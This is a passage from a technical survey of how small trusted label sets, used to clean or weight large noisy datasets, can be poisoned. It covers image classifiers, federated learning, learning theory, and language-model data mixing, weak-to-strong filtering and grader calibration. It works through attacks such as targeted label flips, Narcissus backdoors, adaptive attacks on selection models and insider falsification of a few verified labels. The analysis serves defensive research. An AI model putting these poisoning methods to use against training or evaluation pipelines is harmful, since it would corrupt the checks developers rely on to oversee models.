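Meta-Weight-Net is the only one of the five that corrects weak labels. Zeng and colleagues gave it CIFAR-10 training data with 20 percent of the labels flipped at random. With 100 correct trusted labels, it raised accuracy by 21.19 percentage points over training without a defence. With 20 of the 100 trusted labels wrong, it still raised accuracy by 11.85 points, more than half of the original gain.

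The errors in the trusted set were probably random. Zeng and colleagues do not say how they picked the 20 false labels, but a random sample of 100 from training data with 20 percent false labels would contain about 20. If the 100 images included ten from each class, random errors would leave about eight correct labels per class, enough to outnumber the false ones in almost every class. Backdoor images are different because they all resemble one another and few clean images counteract them.

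Ghosh and Lan found almost no loss from random errors in the trusted set on CIFAR-10, while Zeng and colleagues measured a drop of more than nine points. Ghosh and Lan used ten times as many trusted labels, which may explain the gap, though the studies also differ in other settings.

An attacker who can falsify any 20 labels can do at least as much damage as the experiment measured, because they could falsify the same 20 in the same way. This holds whether or not the experiment's errors were random. The experiment does not show how much worse the damage could be. Twenty flips would be enough to swap the labels of all ten trusted trucks and all ten trusted automobiles. Under Ren and colleagues' reweighting, that should reverse the weights in large parts of both classes. Under Meta-Weight-Net, which uses a shared weighting function, the damage might stay small. Nobody appears to have run either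 test.

Some evidence from the training data suggests that concentrated flips do more damage than scattered ones. Zeng and colleagues relabelled 1,000 randomly chosen cats as dogs, which is 2 percent of CIFAR-10's training images. Overall accuracy fell from 95.33 to 91.77 percent, and accuracy on dogs from 93.50 to 83.78 percent. Flipping 10,000 labels at random lowered overall accuracy to 71.8 percent. Per flip, the concentrated attack reduced overall accuracy about one and a half times as much, and most of the harm fell on two classes. Zeng and colleagues describe such flips as much harder to mitigate than the random ones studied in most research on label noise.

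### What human inspectors catch

Careful checking is supposed to keep bad examples out of the trusted set. To measure how well it works, Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 100 examples poisoned by a different attack, and gave each set to three people. Each person inspected only one set and decided whether each image was clean and correctly labelled.

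| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned examples that inspectors missed |
|---|---|---|
| label only | 1 | 8.33% |
| image and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| image only | 5 | more than 86% |

Inspectors also rejected 9.13 percent of the clean examples. Rejecting a tenth of the images at random would miss about 90 percent of the poisoned ones, so the inspectors hardly did better than chance when the label was correct and only the image had changed. The alterations in these attacks are too small to change what the picture shows.

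Inspection greatly reduces the share of false labels but barely reduces the share of altered images. Suppose a project starts with data in which 10 percent of the labels are false and keeps everything an inspector approves. At the measured error rates, about 1 percent of the approved labels would still be false, or five in a trusted set of 500. If 10 percent of the images were altered instead, about 9.5 percent of the approved images would be altered.

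Even the figure for false labels may be too optimistic when an attacker chooses them, because it comes from three people judging one set in which the false labels were random. Zeng and colleagues left out targeted flips, arguing that people judge one image at a time and so should find both kinds equally hard to spot. That is doubtful, because labelling a truck "frog" is an obvious mistake, whereas labelling it "automobile" is a common honest one. An attacker would prefer the second kind of flip, which is harder to spot, especially in CIFAR-10 images that are only 32 pixels wide.

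### Poisoned examples that get themselves selected

Software often selects which examples people check, or which enter the trusted set unchecked. Zeng and colleagues tested five existing selection methods by having each pick the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images it rated cleanest. None was reliable across attacks, and many selections were worse than random ones.

A selection rule can favour poisoned examples over clean ones. Loss-Scan assumes that a model learns poisoned examples unusually fast, which is true of most backdoors, so it picks images whose loss is still high early in training. But falsely labelled images also have a high loss. When 20 percent of the training labels were false, about 90 percent of the labels that Loss-Scan picked as clean were false. The opposite rule, the small-loss trick, would have worked better against this attack but could let in backdoors that the model learns quickly.

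The second method reconstructs a typical image of each class from a trained model and picks the images closest to it. Against a backdoor attack called Narcissus, every image the method picked for the attacked class was poisoned, although only 10 percent of the images in that class were poisoned. Narcissus alters images so that a model strongly associates them with their class, which probably made the poisoned images look more typical than the clean ones.

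The same weakness could affect active learning, in which software picks the examples that people will label next, often those the current model is least certain about. An attacker who can add images to the unlabelled pool could design them to score highly on the selection rule. The experiments with Loss-Scan and Narcissus concern the selection of clean sets, so they support this only by analogy. The attacker would also have an advantage after selection, because an expert will usually label an altered image according to how it looks.

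An altered image can harm a trusted set even if its label is correct. In an attack called a feature collision, an attacker might alter a photograph of an automobile so that the network represents it like a fire engine. The expert would correctly label it "automobile", but in Ren and colleagues' formula it would then act like a fire engine falsely labeled "automobile". This effect is derived from the formula, and it would fade if the network's representation changed during training. If it lasted, the attacker could poison the trusted set without corrupting any expert.

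### Meta-Sift picks a clean set automatically

The remedy that Zeng and colleagues propose, Meta-Sift, also selects examples by software, but it does not assume a particular kind of attack. It relies on the observation that a model trained only on clean examples makes large errors on poisoned ones. Meta-Sift therefore looks for a way to split the data in two such that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other:

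$$\max_{B}\ \sum_{z\notin B}\ell\big(\theta^*(B);z\big),\qquad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{z\in B}\ell(\theta;z).$$

Here *z* is an example with its label, and *B* is the part used for training, which must contain at least half of the data and the same number of examples from each class. If most examples are clean, the best split should put the clean ones in *B* and leave the poisoned ones out.

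Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between zero and one. A small network like the one in Meta-Weight-Net computes the weight, but without a trusted set to guide it.

1. A classifier trains on all the data for one pass, with every weight equal to one.
2. In a second pass, the classifier and the weighting network train together. The weighting network learns to give low weights to examples that the classifier predicts badly.
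3. Meta-Sift repeats this to obtain five such pairs, called Sifters. Each Sifter weighs a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of every image.
4. It averages the five weights and takes the highest-scoring images of each class.

In one test on CIFAR-10, a single Sifter could select 1,550 images without including a poisoned one. Averaging five Sifters raised this to 5,170, and averaging ten to 5,330.

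Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected never included a poisoned example. Meta-Sift did equally well on traffic signs, faces and small subsets of ImageNet. When I-BAU used the selected images as its trusted set, it reduced the attack's success rate on traffic signs to 10.65 percent, compared with 96.55 percent when it used images drawn at random from the poisoned data. Meta-Weight-Net reached about the same accuracy with the selected images as with a clean trusted set.

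Zeng and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who added noise to the poisoned images so that the existing Sifters gave them high weights. Those Sifters then selected only poisoned images for the attacked class. When Meta-Sift trained new Sifters on the altered data, it again selected only clean images. A selection model is therefore vulnerable if an attacker can study it in advance, and developers need to retrain it on the data they receive.

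Meta-Sift fails once poisoned examples are no longer a minority. It worked when they made up 40 percent of the attacked data, but at 50 percent, between about 12 and 32 percent of the examples it selected were poisoned, depending on the attack. The selected set also has to stay small. On traffic signs, Meta-Sift could reliably select about 10 percent of the data under a targeted label-flipping attack and about 5 percent under Narcissus.

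Weak labels raise a further concern that the experiments do not test. Meta-Sift tends to select examples that a classifier learns easily and that keep a high weight when the image changes slightly. These probably come from the well-covered parts of each class. A trusted set made of them might be free of false labels but still lack fire engines, so it could not correct errors on fire engines.

### SAGE also uses the poisoned examples

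Inspectors looking for clean examples will come across some poisoned ones. Most defences throw these away, but SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, keeps them. On CIFAR-10, its verified set has two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images, for a total of only 22.

Twenty-two images are too few to train a detector, so SAGE trains nothing on them. It first trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. It then compares each training image *i* with each verified image *j* and computes

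$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of the two images, *g*ⱼ is 1 if inspectors found image *j* to be poisoned and 0 if they found it clean, and τ controls how much the closest images dominate. The result is an estimated probability that image *i* is poisoned, and SAGE removes the image if it is at least 0.5.

Han and colleagues tested three attacks that alter images but leave their labels correct, so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. With 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, the defence SAGE found 480 to 500 of them on average and removed 769 to 995 images overall. The attacks' success rates fell from 15 to 100 percent of trials without SAGE to at most 5 percent with it. Another defence, EPIC, did as well against one of the attacks but removed about 20,000 images. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200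 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30 to 10 percent.

SAGE was less effective against backdoors. It reduced the success rate of Narcissus from 91 to 13 percent, but that of Wicked-Blended only from 94 to 46 percent.

The distribution of clean examples across classes mattered more than their number. When they were balanced across classes, two verified poisoned images were enough to find most of the others, and SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images, though the main results imply roughly 270 to 500. When Han and colleagues drew the clean examples without regard to class, it took about five verified poisoned images to find as many, and SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. An image from a class with no clean examples has nothing clean to resemble, so it can look poisoned. Reweighting has a similar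 problem in sparsely covered regions.

With so few verified images, a single wrong verdict could make the method fail. Suppose a poisoned training image gives a weight of 10 to each of the two verified poisoned images and a total weight of 8 to the 20 clean ones. Its estimated probability of being poisoned is 20/28, or 0.71, and SAGE removes it. If an inspector mistakes one of the two poisoned images for a clean one, the probability falls to 10/28, or 0.36, and SAGE keeps the image. The same mistake would make SAGE keep every training image that is equally similar to the two verified poisoned images. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test wrong verdicts and leave this to future work. They argue reasonably that a few dozen images are easier to verify correctly than hundreds, but each verdict also has more influence when there are fewer images.

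SAGE is also of limited use against false weak labels. It compares images without using their class labels, so it can't distinguish a truck falsely labelled "automobile" from a correctly labelled one.

### FLTrust compares participants with the server

In federated learning, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each participant trains the model on its own examples and sends the resulting change in the parameters, called an update, to a server. The server combines the updates, most commonly by averaging them. Because a malicious participant can send any update, a single one can control the average.

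Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small trusted set of its own, the root dataset, with 100 examples by default. In each round the server trains on the root dataset as if it were a participant and obtains its own update, *g*₀. It then gives participant *i*, with update *g*ᵢ, the trust score

$$TS_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i\cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right).$$

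The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and negative if they point in broadly opposite ones. The server rescales each update to the length of its own, so that nobody gains influence by sending a huge one, and averages them with the scores as weights:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_i TS_i}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i .$$

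This closely resembles Ren and colleagues' reweighting, except that FLTrust weighs whole participants instead of single examples.

False labels in the root dataset can make the server favor a malicious update over an honest one. For example, an honest participant sends the update (3, 4), a malicious one sends (−10, 0), and the server's own update is (1, 0). The honest participant scores 0.6 and the malicious one scores 0, so the combined update is (0.6, 0.8), which is the honest update scaled to length 1. If false labels turn the server's update into (−1, 0), the honest participant's score becomes 0 and the malicious one's becomes 1. The combined update is then (−1, 0), which is what the attacker wanted. Completely reversing the server's direction would take many false labels, but weaker contamination would shift the scores the same way.

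With a clean root dataset and 20 percent malicious participants, an attack designed specifically against FLTrust raised its error rate on CIFAR-10 only from 18 to 20 percent. Plain averaging had an error rate of 90 percent under the same attack, no better than guessing. Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the final model can be from the best one, whatever the number of malicious participants. The proof assumes that the root dataset comes from the same distribution as the participants' data, which rules out poisoning. They acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset comes from the internet or is poisoned by an insider, such as an employee who labels data. They suggest that a company can cheaply have its own employees create and label 100 examples. This avoids using data from the internet, but an insider could still poison the examples.

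The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 when the root examples were correctly labelled but a growing share of them came from a single class.

| Share of root examples from one class | No attack | Label-flipping attack | Attack designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 20% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 24% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At 60 percent, a developer testing the model without an attack would see an error rate only three points higher and might not worry, but the designed attack now more than tripled that rate. An insider could therefore weaken FLTrust considerably by choosing which examples go into the root dataset, without falsifying any labels.

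In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) confirm the sensitivity on other data. On a dataset of customer purchases, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 73.91 to 61.9 percent as they raised the bias of the root dataset from 0.1 to 0.7. FLTrust was the most consistent of the defences they compared against several attacks, even with 30 percent malicious participants, but they recommend it only where a developer can collect a small trusted root dataset.

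Some developers already have a root dataset, because a model often goes through ordinary training before the federated stage and the developer can keep part of that data. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, did this with 1,000 sketches in ten classes. With half of the ten participants malicious, FLTrust lowered a backdoor's success rate from 31.3 to 4.0 percent. When all ten were malicious, it gave no protection, although the root dataset was clean. The server uses the root dataset only to choose among the updates it receives, so FLTrust needs at least one honest participant.

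## What theory says when most of the data cannot be trusted

Theorists have studied a more general version of FLTrust's choice among updates, in which most of a dataset may be false and a few verified examples are used to choose among the answers that remain possible. Their main theorems assume that every verified example is correct. The same reasoning shows how many verified examples an attacker would need to falsify, and that number can be the same for 50,000 weak labels as for 50 million.

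### Two clusters and a short list

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced the semi-verified model. An algorithm receives a large dataset in which only a fraction α of the points are genuine, meaning drawn from the distribution of interest. (Earlier, α stood for a step size.) The other points can be arbitrary, and an attacker may have chosen them after seeing the genuine ones. The algorithm also receives a few verified points, which are assumed to be genuine and correspond to the trusted set.

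Suppose 1,000 sensors report the temperature of a tank. Half of the readings are near 20 degrees, half are near 80, and α is one half. The true temperature could be near 20, with an attacker faking the readings near 80, or it could be near 80, with the attacker faking the readings near 20. Both cases can produce the same dataset, so no algorithm can tell them apart from the readings alone, and the overall average of 50 is wrong in both.

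An algorithm can still return both 20 and 80 and guarantee that one of them is close to the truth. Researchers call this list-decodable learning. If α is a quarter, there can be four such clusters, so the list generally needs about 1/α answers. When α exceeds one half, only one cluster can be large enough to be genuine.

Charikar and colleagues prove that this works efficiently for averages in any number of dimensions. If the genuine data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and the dataset is large enough, their algorithm returns a list of about 1/α candidates. At least one is within σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true average, up to a constant factor. If α is at least 0.51, one candidate is enough. The proof relies on the fact that false points resembling the genuine ones hardly shift the answer, while very different ones form separate clusters.

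The result is much weaker for classifiers. Charikar and colleagues note that their general bound is essentially vacuous for linear classification, because a model with all its parameters at zero already meets it. Work on crowdsourcing gives stronger guarantees for labels by using the fact that each worker labels several items.

### How verified points choose from the list

In the tank example, one verified reading near 20 would be enough to identify the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues expect that choosing from a list of *m* candidates takes a number of verified points proportional to log *m*. The chance that a given wrong candidate fits the verified points better than the right one shrinks exponentially with the number of points, so doubling the length of the list requires only a few more verified points.

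*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies this idea to workers who rate items. If a fraction α of the workers are reliable, they form one large cluster because they roughly agree with one another, and at most 1/α clusters can be that large. The manager rates a few items and picks the cluster that best agrees with those ratings. The number of items the manager must rate does not grow with the number of workers. The manager's ratings may contain errors, as long as these are independent and cancel out on average, but an insider's errors would meet neither condition.

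Short lists limit accuracy. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, the best candidate on a list of about 1/α answers can be off by an amount of order √log(1/α). Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can bring this error down to any chosen ε. Its length is

$$L=\exp\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\right),$$

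which does not depend on the number of dimensions. About log *L*/ε² trusted points are enough to choose from the list, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Chen and colleagues assume that all of them are genuine.

### When the number of checks stays constant

In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) consider *N* yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image shows a truck. Each worker answers *r* randomly chosen questions, and a fraction α of the workers is reliable. If reliable workers make no mistakes, an algorithm can recover nearly all the answers whenever α is greater than 1/2ʳ. With ten questions per worker, one reliable worker in about a thousand is enough. The number of verified answers the algorithm needs depends on *r* and the accepted error rate, but not on *N*.

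The threshold is easiest to see when each worker answers two questions, which have four possible pairs of answers. If exactly a quarter of the workers are reliable, the others can make all four pairs equally common, so the data contain no information. If more than a quarter are reliable, the true pair makes up more than a quarter of the responses, so the algorithm can rule out at least one of the other pairs. It then combines these exclusions across all the questions.

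The theorem requires roughly *N*ʳ workers, which is about 2.5 billion for 50,000 images and two questions each. The number of verified answers is constant but can still be large. In the fast algorithm it grows with 2²ʳ, which is about a million when *r* is ten. A slower method needs a number roughly proportional to *r*.

In one of Meister and Valiant's examples, every answer depends on a single verified label. Suppose every image shows a truck, but the workers' responses establish only that, in each pair of images, both show trucks or neither does. Then either all the images show trucks or none do, and one verified label determines which. If that label is false, all *N* answers are wrong.

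Whether more verified labels would help depends on the algorithm. The slower method picks the candidate that agrees with the most verified labels, so with 101 of them an attacker would have to falsify 51. The simplest version of the fast algorithm starts from a default answer for each image and keeps the defaults only if every verified label matches. If "truck" is the default, a single false label makes this version reverse every answer, however many verified labels there are. Before returning the reversed answers, the complete version compares them with further verified labels, and in this example it would report a failure instead. Meister and Valiant do not consider false verified labels, so these consequences are derived from their algorithms.

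Methods that use expert labels to remove bad workers have a similar weakness. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) proves that one expert label can be enough when 40 percent of the workers are perfect and the others behave arbitrarily. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) extends the approach to reliable workers who occasionally make mistakes. When the workers are too divided on an image, the algorithm asks the expert, drops everyone who disagrees with the expert and starts again.

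Suppose 40 of 100 workers correctly call an image a truck and the other 60 call it an automobile. The method removes workers who disagree with the expert's label, so a correct label removes the 60. If the expert's label is falsely "automobile", the method removes the 40 perfect workers and takes every later label from the 60 it was supposed to exclude. This result is also derived here rather than taken from the two theorems, which assume the expert is always right.

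### Six false labels among 100

For classifiers, counting votes shows how hard it is to mislead a developer who is choosing from the list. Suppose the list contains two candidates: A, which is correct, and B, which gives a different answer from A on a fraction ε of inputs. The developer has *M* verified labels on randomly chosen inputs and picks the candidate that agrees with more of them.

Verified labels on inputs where A and B agree cannot distinguish between them. Only about *M*ε labels can, and if all are correct, they all favour A. Changing one of them to B's answer takes a vote from A and gives it to B. The attacker therefore needs a budget of

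$$k>\frac{M\varepsilon}{2}.$$

With 100 verified labels and candidates that disagree on 10 percent of inputs, about ten of the labels determine which candidate is chosen. Flipping five of them produces a tie, and flipping six gives B a majority of six to four. The developer then adopts a classifier that is wrong on 10 percent of inputs. The formula does not include the number of weak labels, so six flips are enough however many weak labels there are.

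In about 95 percent of random samples of 100 labels, the candidates disagree on between 5 and 16 of them, so the attacker needs to flip between three and nine. Six random errors would almost never have the same effect. If the candidates disagree on exactly ten labels, the chance that all six errors fall among those ten is about one in 5.7 million.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) supports the calculation with a bound for attackers who flip a chosen share of the training labels. If a classifier must give one fixed answer for each input, the lowest worst-case error that any algorithm can guarantee is twice that share. If 6 percent of the labels in the trusted set are false, the bound is therefore 12 percent, slightly more than the 10 percent in the example.

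Blanc also proves that randomizing a classifier's answers can halve this error. In the example, the developer could have the classifier pick A's or B's answer to each disputed input at random, in proportion to their verified votes. After six flips, the classifier would give B's answer 60 percent of the time, and its overall error would be 6 percent instead of 10. After four flips, its error would be 4 percent, whereas a majority vote would still have chosen A and made no errors.

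### The cost of the same attack through weak labels

The attack on verified labels works only if B is already on the list, which requires some support from the weak labels. Suppose there are 50,000 weak labels, and A and B disagree on 5,000 of the images. The crowd's labels match A, which is correct, on 3,000 of these images and B on 2,000, the same split as for the fire engines. Suppose also that the developer allows for α as low as 0.2. The list then includes any answer that matches at least 1,000 of the 5,000 disputed labels.

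Without a trusted set, the majority of the weak labels would decide the answer, so an attacker could make B win with 501 flips. A developer with 100 correct verified labels can use them to pick A from the list even if most weak labels favor B. The attacker would then have to remove A from the list by cutting its support below 1,000, which takes 2,001 flips.

| Weak labels | Weak flips needed without a trusted set | Weak flips needed against a correct trusted set | Trusted flips needed |
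|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 501 | 2,001 | 6 |
| 50 million | 500,001 | 2,000,001 | 6 |

A correct trusted set therefore means that an attack through the weak labels needs four times as many flips, but it also creates a target that needs far fewer. If the crowd had labelled all 5,000 disputed images correctly, the attacker would first have to flip 1,000 weak labels to get B onto the list, and then flip the six verified labels.

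The cost stays at six only because the number of verified labels stays at 100. A developer who verified 1 percent of the data would have 500 labels in the small dataset and 500,000 in the large one, and the attacker would need 26 and 25,001 flips. The theorems give developers little reason to do this, since they show that a constant number of correct labels is enough. (In language-model training, covered in the next section, the number of poisoned examples needed can also be nearly constant, but there the poison is in the bulk data.)

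### Theory for partly false verified data

The closest theory covers data whose reliability varies from point to point. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give each point its own known probability of corruption. The semi-verified model is the special case in which that probability is zero for a few points and close to one for the rest. For averages of bounded data, the best possible squared error is, up to a constant factor,

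$$\min_{t}\left(\frac{1}{N(t)}+t^2\right),$$

where *N*(*t*) is the number of points whose corruption probability is at most *t*, and the data lie within a distance of 1 from zero. The formula describes a cutoff. The algorithm uses the points below it and ignores the others.

A dataset might have 500 expert labels, each with a 5 percent chance of corruption, and 50,000 crowd labels, each with an 18 percent chance. Using only the expert labels gives 1/500 + 0.05² = 0.0045, while including the crowd labels gives about 0.032, so the crowd labels are better left out. With 2,000 expert labels, the value falls to 0.003. Adding more expert labels cannot bring it below 0.0025, the square of the experts' corruption rate.

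Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that the attacker can corrupt only a randomly chosen set of points. An insider who picks the most useful labels to corrupt is more dangerous. The researchers also show that their bound is too loose for high-dimensional semi-verified data, where the best achievable error is still unknown.

A theorem in *Robustly Learning Mixtures of k Arbitrary Gaussians* (2020) covers choosing from a list of candidate probability distributions. If the best candidate has an error of at most η and at most a fraction η of the test points are corrupt, an efficient procedure finds a candidate whose error is at most a constant multiple of η. This limits the damage from a few false points but does not rule out the six-label attack, in which 6 percent of the labels cause a 10 percent error.

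*Robust Learnability of Sample-Compressible Distributions under Noisy or Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) instead splits the data for the choice into groups and makes a separate choice with each. To withstand *s* corrupted points, it uses 2*s* + 1 groups, so at least *s* + 1 are clean. Withstanding six corrupted points would take 13 groups, or 1,300 labels at 100 per group. In the example with candidates A and B, a single vote over all 1,300 labels would withstand more than six, since an attacker would need about 66 flips to win it.

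All these calculations are too optimistic if the attacker can see the verified inputs before the list exists. The attacker could then use weak labels to promote a wrong candidate that differs from the truth mainly where there are few verified points. If only one of the 100 verified inputs falls in the disputed 10 percent, one flip decides the choice, and if none does, the attacker needs no false verified labels. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) describes this difficulty for attackers who see all the data. It sets aside test points at random and proves that the choice works for every list the attacker could cause. *Settling the Robust Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians* (2020) takes a similar approach. A manager can avoid part of the problem by choosing and rating items only after the crowd has finished, as Steinhardt and colleagues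 do.

### Ordinary weak labels are mostly right

The semi-verified model assumes less reliable data than many crowdsourced datasets contain. On CIFAR-10, for example, more than 80 percent of individual crowd labels are correct. If α is well above one half, an algorithm can narrow the list to one answer without verified points, so false verified points cannot affect the choice. The algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues also needs no expert labels when 70 percent of the workers are perfect.

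The model also treats every wrong label as if an attacker had chosen it. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with independent random flips. Given enough data, many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy despite random flips at any rate below one half, but labels chosen by an attacker force an error rate at least roughly as large as their share of the data. Crowd workers confuse some classes more than others, such as truck and automobile, so their errors fall between these extremes.

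Overall accuracy can be high even when most people get some questions wrong. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60 percent of respondents agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg). On such questions α is below one half, and the semi-verified model fits. These questions may also be rare in the trusted set. If they make up 2 percent of a dataset, 100 random verified labels would include about two of them, and an attacker could control the outcome by falsifying both.

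When most weak labels are correct, they could outweigh a false trusted label. Reweighting and DUTI can let a single trusted label override all the weak labels around it, which makes sense only if α is small.

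## Compromised labellers and insiders in language-model training

The six-flip attack works because 100 verified labels determine the choice between two answers, however large the dataset is. Language-model developers also use small sets of reliable labels to control large amounts of cheap data, such as when they mix training sources, filter the answers of weaker models or correct the scores of automatic graders. In language-model training, a trusted label can be the right answer to a question, a whole written reply, or a judgement about which of two replies is better.

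### Choosing a mixture of data sources

Developers often fine-tune a language model on data from several sources. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ScaleBiO*, find the proportions by bilevel optimization:

$$\min_{p}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(p)\big),\qquad \theta^*(p)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{p_i}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell(\theta;a_{ij}).$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of source *i* in the mixture, *n*ᵢ is its number of examples, and *a*ᵢⱼ is one of them. *L*ᵥₐₗ is the loss on a validation set, which serves as the trusted set. The formula resembles Ren and colleagues' reweighting, but it gives one weight to each source instead of one to each example.

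Pan and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model, with 1,000 validation examples each time.

| Test | Validation set | Training data | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1,000 clean replies | 1,000 clean replies and 9,000 replaced by a full stop | almost nothing for the noisy source |
| Languages | 600 Chinese and 400 English examples | 40,000 in each language | close to 6:4 |
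| Quality | 1,000 replies by GPT-4 | 1,000 replies by GPT-4 and 9,000 by a weaker model | more for the GPT-4 source |

They then applied the method to models with up to 32 billion parameters. For general instructions, it drew 10,000 of the 4.2 million examples in 18 sources. For mathematics, it drew 20,000 of the 2.4 million examples in ten sources. The largest model solved 87.1 percent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 78.1 percent after training on equally weighted sources.

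All of these validation sets were honest, but the noise test makes it easy to calculate the effect of false replies. Suppose an attacker replaces a fraction *f* of the validation replies with full stops. If the noisy source makes up a share *p* of the training mixture, an ideal model answers with a full stop with probability *p*. The part of the validation loss that depends on *p* is −*f* log *p* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = *f*. Ten false replies in 1,000 would give the noisy source a share of 1 percent, or 100 examples in a mixture of 10,000. Each false reply would bring back ten bad examples, but the damage would grow only in proportion to the number of false replies. One false reply cannot take over a region, whereas one false label can when every example has its own weight.

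An insider could also change the mixture without writing anything false. In the language test, the learned shares followed the validation set's ratio of 6:4. Replacing 100 of the Chinese validation examples with English ones would probably move the shares to about 5:5 and so change the weight of 80,000 training examples.

### Filtering a weaker model's answers

In weak-to-strong training, a capable model learns from a less capable model's labels. OpenAI researchers introduced this setup in 2023 as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Many of the weak labels are wrong, so some methods use ground-truth labels, which are known to be correct, to decide which weak labels to trust.

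Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict from the weak teacher's internal state at the end of an answer whether that answer is correct. They train it on questions with known answers, marking each of the teacher's answers right or wrong. The network then scores the teacher's answers to new questions, and the stronger student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

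In a test of general knowledge, a teacher model with one billion parameters answered 43.1 percent of questions correctly. A student with 13 billion parameters reached 74.7 percent after training on a random selection of the teacher's answers, 80.9 percent after training on those chosen by a filter, and 81.2 percent after training on correct answers. The filter was trained on a different benchmark. The labels used to train such a filter may therefore come from a public dataset compiled for another purpose, whose editing the developers don't control.

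If the answer key says C where B is right, the filter is trained to treat the teacher's correct answer B as an error and the wrong answer C as correct. Such false entries could matter most where the teacher is rarely right. Suppose it answers 50 of 1,000 questions correctly. Uzunoğlu and colleagues reweight the correct and incorrect answers to offset their unequal numbers, and if both groups get the same total weight, each correct answer counts 19 times as much as each wrong one. Five false entries that match the teacher's wrong answers would then make up 5 of 55 supposedly correct examples, or 9 percent of that group's weight. Any errors that get through could also spread, because in one version of the method each trained student becomes the next teacher. These effects are inferred from the method's design, since Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not falsify any ground-truth labels.

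Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use ground truth to find out when the strong model needs no help. They train it to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question, using other datasets with known answers. Above a probability of 0.8, the strong model trains on its own answer. Below that, it trains on the weak label, slightly adjusted towards the labels of similar questions:

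$$\text{new label} = 0.9 \times \text{weak label} + 0.1 \times \text{weighted average of the other labels}.$$

With GPT-2 as the weak model and a 14-billion-parameter strong model, this raised accuracy on science questions from 77.9 to 83.3 percent. Training the strong model on ground-truth labels gave 93.4 percent.

The adjustment limits how far an error can spread between questions. Labels lie between 0 and 1. If all similar questions are labelled 0, a weak label of 0.55 falls to 0.495 and is reversed, but a label of 0.56 stays just above one half. The estimate of what the model knows is more vulnerable to false labels. For a question with two possible answers, flipping the ground-truth label always reverses the conclusion about whether the model knew the answer. Enough flips in one subject could lead the method to replace correct weak labels with the strong model's mistakes.

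### Calibrating a model that grades answers

The human grades that developers use to estimate a language-model grader's error rates are trusted labels too. Let *s* be the share of correct answers that the grader approves, *f* the share of wrong answers that it approves, and *q* the share of all answers that it approves. The corrected estimate of how many answers are right is

$$\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

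Suppose experts grade 100 answers and find 50 correct and 50 wrong. The grader approves 45 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2. On the full set of answers it approves 62 percent, and the corrected estimate is (0.62 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 60 percent.

Now suppose an expert falsely marks as correct five wrong answers that the grader had rejected. The grader has then approved 45 of the 55 answers labelled correct and ten of the 45 labelled wrong, so the corrected estimate rises to about 67 percent. The five false labels add almost seven percentage points to the model's reported score, whether the grader has judged 10,000 answers or 10 million. If developers use such scores to choose between two models or training methods, a small difference can decide the choice.

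### Doing without trusted labels

Some methods judge weak labels by their consistency alone. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, ask the weak model each question several times, varying the wording or the order of the choices. In their filtering method, the strong model trains only on the half of the questions where the answers vary least. In their reweighting method, answers that appear more often get more weight. If the five answers to a question are 2, 5, 10, 10 and 5 percent, their formula gives "2 percent" a score of about 0.16 and the other two answers about 0.42 each.

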